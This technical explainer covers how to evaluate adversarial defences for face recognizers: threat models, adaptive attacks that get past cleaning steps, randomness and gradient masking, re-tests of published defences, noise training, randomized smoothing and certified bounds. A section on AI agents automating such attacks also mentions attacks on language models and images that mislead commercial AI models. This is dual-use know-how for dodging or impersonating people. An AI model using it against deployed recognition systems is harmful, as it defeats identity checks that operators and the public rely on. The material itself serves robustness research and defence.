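A test begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can refute the claim that a defence works. For a face recognizer, the threat model must specify whether the attacker is trying to avoid being recognized (dodging) or to be taken for someone else (impersonation), the threshold for a match, which pixels the attacker may change and by how much, and what access the attacker has to the network and its defence. A testable claim might be that the system still accepts 90% of genuine pairs, at a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000, when an attacker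 with full access may repaint a patch covering 20% of the face.

The evaluator has to stay within these limits. If the designers claim protection only against patterned spectacles, a successful attack with a patterned face mask reveals a weakness that users should know about, but does not refute the claim.

Limits on the attacker's computing time are harder to justify. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 rounds of gradient descent but not 1,000. Athalye and colleagues note that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

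### Attacking the whole system

Many defences add a step before the network, such as cleaning up the image. An attacker has to find a perturbation that still works after this step, but the step may have no useful gradient. For example, reducing the number of colour levels rounds every pixel value. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

Athalye and colleagues solved this with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. Let *g* be the cleaning step and *f* the network. Cleaning changes the picture only a little, so *g*(*x*) is close to *x*. The attacker runs the complete system as usual, but computes the gradient as if the cleaning step had done nothing:

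$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many rounds the attack still succeeds. It got past both colour reduction and JPEG compression on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects.

Other defences try to detect attacks. *The Odds are Odd* compares the network's scores for a picture with its scores for noisy copies of that picture, and rejects the picture if they differ too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) perturbed the attacked picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another category. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and none once the attack also accounted for the noise. An impersonation attack on an open-set face recognizer is similar, because it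 moves the attacker's embedding towards that of a real person.

The attack must also optimise a quantity that corresponds to success. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that has one detector per category and accepts a picture if the detector for the category the network predicts approves it. The designers' own attack did not concentrate on that detector, so it wasted part of its permitted change on others. Tramèr and colleagues chose a target category first, made the network predict it, and then attacked only that category's detector. The share of pictures that withstood the attack fell from 30% to 11%.

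### Averaging over randomness

A recognizer that uses noise or occlusion only during training produces the same output every time for the same picture, so an attacker can use its gradient directly. But some systems also randomly add noise, drop pixels or resize the picture during recognition. Their gradient changes from run to run, and a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next.

The remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to average the gradient over many draws before each step:

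$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are independent draws of the random change. One defence enlarged each picture by a random amount and padded it at random positions. Under its designers' strongest attack, which used a small set of fixed patterns, the network still recognized 32.8% of the pictures it had originally recognized. The designers ruled out an attack on a larger set of patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used averaging to reduce the figure to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

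ME-Net, one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested, comes closer to random-occlusion training. It drops a large share of each picture's pixels at random, estimates the missing values from the rest, and trains the network on the results. During recognition, it also drops and estimates pixels in each new picture. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, an attack that did not average over the random masks left accuracy at 35%. Averaging over 40 masks at every step reduced it to 15%.

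But when Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained network without the masking step, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. They found that the method they tested for estimating missing pixels barely changed the masked pictures, so the network had in effect trained on pictures full of holes. This seems to have given it a little robustness to perturbations chosen to fool it. The pictures showed animals and vehicles, and the holes were scattered pixels, so the result can't be applied directly to faces with a covered area.

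ME-Net combined with adversarial training reached 50% accuracy under the attack without averaging, but only 32% under the attack with averaging. The same type of network reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak for the randomized system, so the network never trained on its worst cases.

The attack has to average over the defence's randomness at every step. Mixup Inference, another randomized defence, was originally tested by averaging the finished perturbations from several separate attacks, each of which handled the randomness poorly. Accuracy under that test was about 57%. When Tramèr and colleagues ran each step of the attack through the complete random procedure, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

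Randomness also makes it harder to count an attacker's successes. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomized defence that misclassified unperturbed pictures 5% to 10% of the time by chance, so an attacker could succeed by resubmitting the same picture until it was misclassified. A test of a randomized face recognizer therefore has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets and whether one success is enough.

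### Searching long enough

A defence can look strong because the evaluator stopped the attack too soon. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with Ensemble Diversity, a defence that combines several networks. Its accuracy under attack was 48% when tested with its designers' code. Tripling the attack's step size reduced accuracy to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 rounds and 10% with 250, and repeating the attack three times per picture reduced it to 7%.

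They then switched to another kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered picture the network already misclassifies and moves it back towards the original for as long as the network stays wrong. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times reduced it to zero. All of these methods existed before the defence was tested.

A simple way to check whether an attack ran long enough is to double the number of rounds and see if the success rate rises. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with changes of up to 8/255 usually need fewer than 100 or 1,000 rounds, depending on the case, while black-box attacks may take more than 100,000 queries. They also cite earlier work in which ten random starting points were effective. Tong and colleagues' 40 rounds were enough for undefended face recognizers, but a low success rate on a defended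 one would need to be checked with twice as many.

### Counting the best attack on each picture

An evaluator normally tries several attacks, and should count a photograph as safe only if all of them fail on it. Suppose one attack fools a recognizer on half the photographs and another fools it on the other half. Their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker with access to the system can try both on each photograph and keep whichever works, so none of the photographs is safe.

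Let $r_a(x)$ be 1 if the recognizer is still right about picture *x* after attack *a*, and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy to report for *N* pictures is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a} r_a(x_i),$$

which takes the most successful attack separately for each picture. Choosing the single attack with the best overall result gives the defence a higher score, and averaging over attacks can raise it further.

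The attacks also have to differ from one another. Two close variants of PGD tend to fail on the same pictures, so adding the second reveals little. Testing an adversarially trained network only with the attack used in its training is especially risky, because the network may have adapted to that attack's peculiarities.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Many weak defences look strong because of gradient masking. Small perturbations to the original picture can still fool the network, but its gradient no longer points towards them. An attack that follows the gradient therefore misses them, though an attacker who searches in another way can still succeed.

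Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of gradient masking. A step such as rounding can make the gradient zero or wrong, random changes can make it unreliable, and a very long chain of computations can make it vanish or grow out of control. Designers often introduce masking unintentionally.

One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients deliberately. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down, and the gradient at one point is useless a short distance away. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, which showed that the defence had made an adversarially trained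 network much easier to fool.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking that a reader can look for in published results:

- **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without it can, so the white-box attack should do at least as well.
- **One step beats many.** If the fast gradient sign method fools the network more often than PGD, the longer attack is probably getting stuck.
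- **Random search succeeds where the gradient fails.** Trying 100,000 random changes should not uncover a damaging perturbation that a working gradient attack has missed.
- **A larger limit does not help.** The success rate should rise as the attacker gets more freedom.
- **Unlimited perturbations do not reach 100% success.** An attacker who may change every pixel value by half the scale can turn any photograph into the same plain grey. A recognizer that still seems to identify people at that limit has merely defeated a faulty attack.

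Thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, showed the first sign. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

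A defence that survives transfer attacks may still be weak, since Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best of these attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Transfer attacks on face systems are still a practical danger, however. A lack of clear warning signs doesn't prove robustness either, since *The Odds are Odd* showed none and its defence still failed.

### What re-tests have found

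Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers claimed that these defences withstood white-box attacks, but gave no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits the designers had set.

The two defences without masking both used forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either defence, though both were only modestly robust. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to about 8/255, and the other defence kept 15% with changes half as large.

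By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences they chose from three leading conferences. Many of the designers had used an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to show a variety of ideas, not at random, so the result can't be used to estimate how many defences fail. Some of the thirteen, including ME-Net, also kept part of their robustness.

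"Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, shrinks the picture to several sizes, adds Gaussian noise to each version, enlarges them all to full size, and adds noise again. It also shifts colours and contrast at random. The network processes the versions together, and classifiers attached to several of its layers each score the possible answers. A rule called CrossMax rescales these scores and takes the third-highest one for each answer, which limits the influence of any one layer. All of this happens during both training and recognition, so an attacker faces new noise each time.

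In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked the original test of the defence. They rebuilt the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have a damaging perturbation nearby, then ran the original attack on the rebuilt network. The attack found the perturbation only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to measure the defence.

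They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives the percentage of pictures the network still got right, with changes of up to 8/255. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
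| The same, averaged over the random changes | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax, which had masked the gradient, with a plain average. The attackers computed the perturbation on this altered copy of the system and then applied it to the real one.

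Zhang and colleagues report a success rate on CIFAR-100 of 52% for AutoAttack and over 85% for the adaptive attack. Like Tong and colleagues' rates, both figures include the network's ordinary errors, which make up about 36 percentage points of each. AutoAttack removed about a quarter of the answers the network got right on clean images, and the adaptive attack removed almost four fifths, so AutoAttack understated the damage even more than the published rates suggest. The figures come from 100 test pictures, with ten runs each to allow for the randomness.

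Fort discovered a mistake in an earlier version of the re-test. Each stage of the attack measured its permitted change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original picture, so the final perturbations were up to ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished pictures and check them with a separate program, which would be a good precaution in any test of a face recognizer.

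They conclude that among defences without a proof, only those based on adversarial training have held up. Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but its guarantee is proven, so a weak attack can't make it look more robust than it is.

Testing with fixed attacks has also misled researchers in related fields. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that it made defences against the reconstruction of training data look stronger than they were.

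### Can AI agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how far AI agents could automate them. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to return perturbed versions that fool the defence. The benchmark has 51 implementations from published research and 24 homework-like ones, which teachers had rewritten to be easy to analyse.

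The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of the homework-like ones. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the homework-like defences (75%), but only 13% of the real-world ones.

A defence that went unbroken in this benchmark may not be robust. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its clean accuracy, and many of the failed attacks involved software problems. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a programming library, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. When the code did run, masked gradients were a common obstacle that the agents did not overcome.

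These results are from 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. Simple attacks remain dangerous too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used PGD on public networks to make images that caused commercial AI models to misidentify people.

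### A checklist for claims about face recognizers

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues list many common mistakes but warn against applying the list blindly, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the best defences fail a few. The same caution applies to this shorter list for face recognition.

1. **The claim is specific.** It names dodging or impersonation, the match threshold, the size or area of the perturbation, and what the attacker knows.
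2. **The attacker knew the defence** and attacked the complete system, including any cleaning step or detector.
3. **The attack averaged over randomness** if the system uses any during recognition.
4. **The search was long enough.** Doubling the rounds changed nothing, and the attacker tried several starting points.
5. **The attacks were varied.** They included one that needs no gradient and one that the network had not met in training, and the evaluators counted the best attack on each photograph.
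6. **The results show no sign of masking.** Success rises with the size of the perturbation and reaches 100% when there is no limit.
7. **There are baselines.** The researchers report accuracy on clean faces, the same attacks on an undefended recognizer, and random noise or random patterns of the same size.
8. **The code and the trained network are public,** so that somebody else can try to break the defence.

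## How much does noise training help against chosen perturbations?

*Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed noise training as a defence against attackers as well as poor-quality cameras. It argued that Gaussian noise alters each image in many directions and makes the network's confidence change more smoothly. But random noise seldom produces the damaging changes that an attacker looks for.

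### How close the nearest error lies

The error rate in random noise gives an estimate of how far away the nearest damaging change is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, begin with a simple case in which a flat boundary separates the pictures a network gets right from those it gets wrong. Let a photograph lie at l2 distance *d* from this boundary, and add Gaussian noise of strength σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The network makes an error when the draw exceeds *d*, so its error rate μ is

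$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here Φ(*t*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 pixel values, here scaled from 0 to 1. If the noise has strength σ = 0.1 and the recognizer gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, from the clean image. A typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √37,632, or 19.4, from the clean image, which is 83 times as far. Spread evenly over all pixel values, a change of 0.23 is less than a third of one step per value on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

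The boundary moves away very slowly as the error rate falls. If noise training cut the rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the distance to the nearest error would grow from 0.23 to 0.37. At one in a billion, it would be 0.60.

Ford and colleagues explain this with a sphere. Nearly all noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius 19.4 centred on the original photograph, and the boundary is a plane that cuts through it. A plane 0.23 from the centre would cut off almost half the sphere's surface in three dimensions, but it cuts off only 1% in 37,632 dimensions, because almost all the surface there lies very near the equator parallel to the plane.

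The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, but real networks have curved ones, so the researchers tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. Damaging perturbations are therefore about as close as the error rate in noise suggests, and explaining them requires no strange property of neural networks.

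The prediction can still be far too optimistic for a particular picture. With noise of strength 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting "poodle" found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong answer succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

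### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

One part of the argument holds for every network, whatever the shape of its boundary. Let *E* be the set of all pictures that the network gets wrong, and let μ, the share of noisy copies that fall in *E*, be below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then limits the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error:

$$\operatorname{median}\ d(x+\text{noise},\,E)\ \le\ -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

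A flat boundary reaches this limit, and no other shape with the same error rate does better. The error rate in noise has to be below about three in ten million for at least half of the noisy faces at σ = 0.1 to be more than 0.5 away from any error.

The inequality applies to noisy copies, but an attacker usually starts from a clean photograph. The errors could all lie near the noisy copies, far enough from the clean photograph to leave it a wide margin of safety. But a small pocket of errors could instead lie right beside the clean photograph, where noise almost never lands. The network would then make almost no errors on noisy copies and still be easy to fool. A low error rate in noise is necessary for noisy faces to be safe, but it doesn't guarantee that the clean photograph is safe.

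Noise training has particular trouble with pockets of misclassified images close to the original. At σ = 0.1, the training copies lie at a Euclidean distance of about 19.4 from the original, while a whole-image attack limited to 8/255 per pixel value can move the image at most 6.1. Training at one fixed strength therefore hardly ever samples the region the attacker searches. Mixing in weaker noise brings some copies closer, but they still lie in random directions from the original.

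A network can also withstand small perturbations yet be less accurate in noise than an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained on handwritten digits. It withstood small perturbations, but in Gaussian noise of strength 0.3 it got 78.2% of the digits right, while an ordinary network got 96.9%. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes. This suits black-and-white digits but would hardly work on faces, which have many intermediate tones.

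### Attacks on networks trained with noise

Ford and colleagues also used 100-step PGD to attack networks trained on images with Gaussian noise. For each training image, they chose the noise strength at random between zero and a fixed limit. Noise training made the networks moderately robust to small perturbations, but less so than adversarial training did. Both methods increased the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the network could tolerate, with adversarial training having the larger effect on distance and noise training the larger effect on noise tolerance.

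On ImageNet, with an upper limit of 0.4, noise training raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than two percentage points. But accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at low contrast. The pattern was more extreme on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network got right, averaged over five levels of damage.

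| Training on CIFAR-10 | Speckle noise | Fog | Low contrast | All kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8 | 90.4 | 92.2 | 76.3 |
| Adversarial | 81.8 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 80.9 |
| Noise up to σ = 0.1 | 91.1 | 71.5 | 58.9 | 81.2 |
| Noise up to σ = 0.4 | 84.6 | 51.8 | 41.5 | 74.7 |

Among these networks, noise training up to 0.1 is the best choice for accuracy in noise, but adversarial training is preferable if the concern is attacks.

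Noise training also helped less when the noisy ImageNet pictures had been saved as JPEGs, raising accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the highest noise level, the noise-trained network got 57% of the uncompressed pictures right but only 10% of the compressed ones, although people can barely see the difference between the two. Cameras and photo archives often store faces as JPEGs, so a recognizer trained on freshly generated noise should be tested on compressed files too.

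Networks trained on noise also still misclassify far too many noisy pictures for the decision boundary to have moved far away. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 got 99.9% of the noisy training pictures right, but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise. Another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, misclassified at least one in 1,000 noisy copies of about 40% of the test pictures. If the boundary is flat, each of those pictures is within 0.31 of one that the network gets wrong.

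Accuracy in noise is still useful as an easy check on other defences. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that Athalye and colleagues had already shown to rely on gradient masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that is said to withstand small perturbations but doesn't improve accuracy in noise is therefore suspect. JPEG compression fits this pattern, since it hardly changed accuracy in noise for the face recognizers that Kang and colleagues tested.

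Noise training did worse in a test on industrial inspection. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) trained two detectors of defective products on pictures with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1, then attacked them with PGD limited to 2/255 per pixel value. The noise could be more than ten times as strong as the perturbation. A detector's score was the percentage chance that it ranks a defective item as more suspicious than a sound one, so guessing scores 50. Without an attack, the two detectors averaged 99.2 and 97.8. Under attack they averaged 0.45 and 2.7, which means the attacker had reversed nearly every ranking. The paper's own diffusion-based defence averaged 96.9. Ranking products by how unusual they look differs from recognizing faces, but the test shows that training on noise larger than the perturbation doesn't necessarily protect against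 it.

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) measured how a network's internal activity varies when images are perturbed, then injected noise with the same correlations. Correlations measured with random Gaussian noise gave almost as much robustness to white-box attacks as those measured with attacked images. Random noise may therefore be more useful for measuring how the network's activity varies than for adding evenly to every pixel.

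No one seems to have published an experiment that tests a face recognizer trained with random noise as the only change against an attacker with full access to the model. Recent work on defending face recognizers has concentrated on optimised changes to images. *StyleAT* (2026), for example, trains on attacks that alter a face's appearance and adds a few rounds of PGD. Results on other kinds of images suggest that noise training alone might give a face recognizer anything from a moderate gain to none.

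### Adding noise during recognition as well

Randomized smoothing trains the network on noise and then uses noise again during recognition. The system makes many noisy copies of the probe, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker has to move the picture before this vote can change. With only two possible answers, the proof goes as follows:

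1. Suppose the network gives the right answer on a share *p* of the noisy copies, where *p* is more than one half.
2. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of δ. Some pictures that were rare in the cloud become common, and others become rare.
3. Nobody knows which pictures the network gets wrong, so the proof assumes the worst. The wrong answers may take up a share of only 1 − *p* of the original cloud, and they do most harm where the shift makes pictures more common.
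4. At a point *z* away from the original photograph, the shift multiplies the density of the cloud by $\exp\big(\delta\cdot z/\sigma^2-\lVert\delta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)$. This factor grows steadily in the direction of δ, so in the worst case all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat plane at right angles to δ.
5. That plane lies σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the original photograph. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud towards it by the length of δ, so the share of right answers falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big)$.
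6. The share stays above one half, and the vote stays right, as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With more than two answers, the same bound holds if *p* is the share of the most common one. If the runner-up's share, $p_B$, is also known, the radius can be slightly larger: $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$.

For *p* = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the radius *R* is 0.23, which is also the distance to the nearest error in the worked example of the face crop. That example assumed a flat boundary, but voting guarantees that there are no errors within this distance, whatever the boundary's shape. If the boundary is flat, voting never changes the network's answer and adds only this guarantee. Voting makes the system more robust where the boundary is jagged, because a small pocket of errors near the clean photograph affects too few noisy copies to change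 the outcome.

The theorem holds for any network, but it is useful only if *p* is high, and an ordinary network has not learned to recognize very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the network on noise of the same strength as they use in the vote. The guarantee comes from the vote, so a noise-trained recognizer that processes each probe only once has no guarantee.

### The price of the guarantee

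The system can't compute *p* exactly, so it estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and allows for sampling error. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the sample size limits the certified radius to about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000, at 99.9% confidence. Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Voting on 100 copies without a certificate takes 0.15 seconds.

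The system abstains if the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of unperturbed ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force abstentions with a perturbation slightly smaller than *R*. This could be a serious gap for a face recognizer that treats an abstention as "no match", because an attacker could then dodge recognition without changing the winner of the vote.

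The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the system gets right and certifies at a given radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of guaranteed defences, describes it as a lower bound on accuracy under attack, since some uncertified pictures may also be safe. Cohen and colleagues report these percentages for ImageNet:

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Best noise strength σ |
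|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 |

Stronger noise makes it possible to certify robustness to larger perturbations, but it also destroys more of the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found this trade-off to be inherent in smoothing, so better training is unlikely to remove it entirely.

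### Smoothed face recognizers under attack

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) applied randomized smoothing to a closed-set face recognizer that tells ten celebrities apart. The recognizer took images of 224 by 224 pixels and was built on VGG-Face, with new final layers trained on about 3,200 photographs. Each smoothed version chose its answer by a vote across 1,000 noisy copies of the image. The table gives the percentage of 470 test photographs that each version classified correctly under white-box PGD attacks with an l2 limit.

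| Recognizer | No attack | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.9 | 70.9 | 22.1 | 3.2 |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.25 | 98.5 | 95.5 | 81.1 | 53.0 |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.5 | 97.7 | 93.6 | 87.9 | 71.7 |
| Smoothed, σ = 1 | 93.0 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 83.0 |

A perturbation of size 3 is faint, changing each pixel value by about two steps out of 255 if spread evenly over the picture. It ruined the undefended recognizer, but the version trained on the strongest noise lost only ten percentage points.

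The certificates don't account for most of this robustness. With 1,000 copies, the version with σ = 0.25 could certify a radius of at most about 0.6, yet it got 53% right at size 3. Even with σ = 1, the limit is about 2.5. Beyond these limits, the figures show only that this attack failed. It ran for 20 rounds, and Wu and colleagues' formula for it doesn't average over the noise, so a stronger attack might well lower the 83%. The task was also easy. Noise of strength 1 is as large as the whole range from black to white, and a recognizer that has to tell thousands of people apart would probably lose more than six points of accuracy to it.

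The experiment used noise both in training and in the vote, so it can't show how much the training contributed. Separating the two effects would require a fifth row in the table, with results for the noise-trained network without the vote.

### Why spectacle frames defeat smoothing

Wu and colleagues then attacked the same smoothed recognizers with the spectacle frames of Sharif and colleagues, applied digitally and optimised for up to 300 rounds. At all three noise strengths, accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak versions of the attack, and often almost to zero under strong ones.

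The frames cover 6.5% of the picture, or about 9,800 of its 150,528 pixel values. Changing each of these by half the range from black to white moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 0.5 × √9,800, or about 49. Changing each by the full range moves it about 99. A recognizer that uses noise of strength 1 and is right on 99% of the noisy copies has a certified radius of 2.33, so the frames can move the picture 21 to 42 times that far. Even turning two pixels from black to white moves it √6, or 2.45, which is outside the radius.

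Adding more noise would not solve the problem, because certifying a distance of 49 with 100,000 noisy copies would require a σ of about 13. That is thirteen times the range from black to white, and nothing of the face would remain.

A perturbation beyond the certified radius can still fail, because the certificate covers only perturbations within that radius. This one probably succeeds because of how far it moves the picture in a single direction. The noise moves the picture very far in total, but only by about σ in any one direction. A frame that moves it by 49σ in one well-chosen direction therefore stands out clearly from the noise, however grainy the copies look to a person.

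Wu and colleagues conclude that smoothing and ordinary adversarial training prepare a network for the wrong kind of change, a small one across the whole image, whereas the frames make a large change to a small area. Training on patches that an attack had chosen worked much better in their tests.

Smoothing did better against stickers on stop signs. The version with σ = 0.25 classified slightly more than 60% of the signs correctly under strong attacks, compared with less than 50% for the best adversarially trained network. The test used only 40 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and smoothing's accuracy was almost 40 percentage points lower than on clean pictures. But the test shows that the result for spectacle frames doesn't necessarily extend to every patch.

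### Guarantees for embeddings

Ordinary smoothing takes a vote over a fixed list of answers, which an open-set recognizer doesn't have. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) describes the same obstacle in image search, where smoothing can't be applied directly because the system looks for the nearest embedding in a gallery.

Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, replaced the vote with an average. If *f* turns a picture into an embedding of length 1, the smoothed embedding *g* is the mean over all noisy copies:

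$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(x+z)\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

This average can move only slowly. Shift the picture a tiny distance in some direction, and the copies ahead of the centre gain weight while the copies behind it lose weight, each in proportion to its distance $z_1$ along that direction. No embedding is longer than 1, so *g* moves by at most $\mathbb{E}|z_1|/\sigma^2$ per unit of shift. For Gaussian noise that gives

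$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\ \approx\ 0.80\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}.$$

Now let $c_1$ be the centre of the nearest category's embeddings and $c_2$ the centre of the next nearest. The boundary between the two lies halfway, at a distance from *g*(*x*) of

$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert c_2-g(x)\rVert^2-\lVert c_1-g(x)\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert c_2-c_1\rVert}.$$

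(Pautov and colleagues print the denominator squared, but their derivation gives this form.) To change the answer, the attacker has to move the embedding at least this far, which takes a perturbation of at least 1.25σγ.

The same reasoning works for verification. If the smoothed embedding lies at a distance *d* from the reference and the system accepts anything closer than *t*, no perturbation smaller than 1.25σ|*t* − *d*| can change the decision, whether the attacker is trying to undo a match or impersonate someone.

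These radii are small for faces. In the ArcFace network that Deng and colleagues measured, the centres of two neighbouring people were on average 67 degrees apart, a straight-line distance of 1.10. A smoothed embedding exactly on its centre would be 0.55 from the boundary, which gives a radius of 0.69σ. Real embeddings scatter around the centre, and averaging over noisy copies shortens them, so the typical radius would be smaller still. By comparison, the vote among ten people gave a radius of 2.33σ when 99% of the copies were identified correctly.

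Pautov and colleagues tested their method on pictures of birds and everyday objects. The task resembled open-set face recognition because the system had to sort pictures into categories absent from training, with one or five examples of each. Adding noise to 30% of the training pictures made the smoothed systems more accurate and more robust. The system could not decide on 1.2% to 3.8% of the pictures. The researchers used gradient attacks only on smoothed networks and tested plain networks with random changes, which rarely fooled them, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of noise training either.

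*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) used smoothing to certify face recognizers against changes to a face's appearance that leave the person's identity intact. Three recognizers withstood the attacks fairly well, but their certified accuracy was very low. Low certified accuracy can also result from an overly cautious proof, so it doesn't establish the paper's claim that stronger attacks would fool the recognizers.

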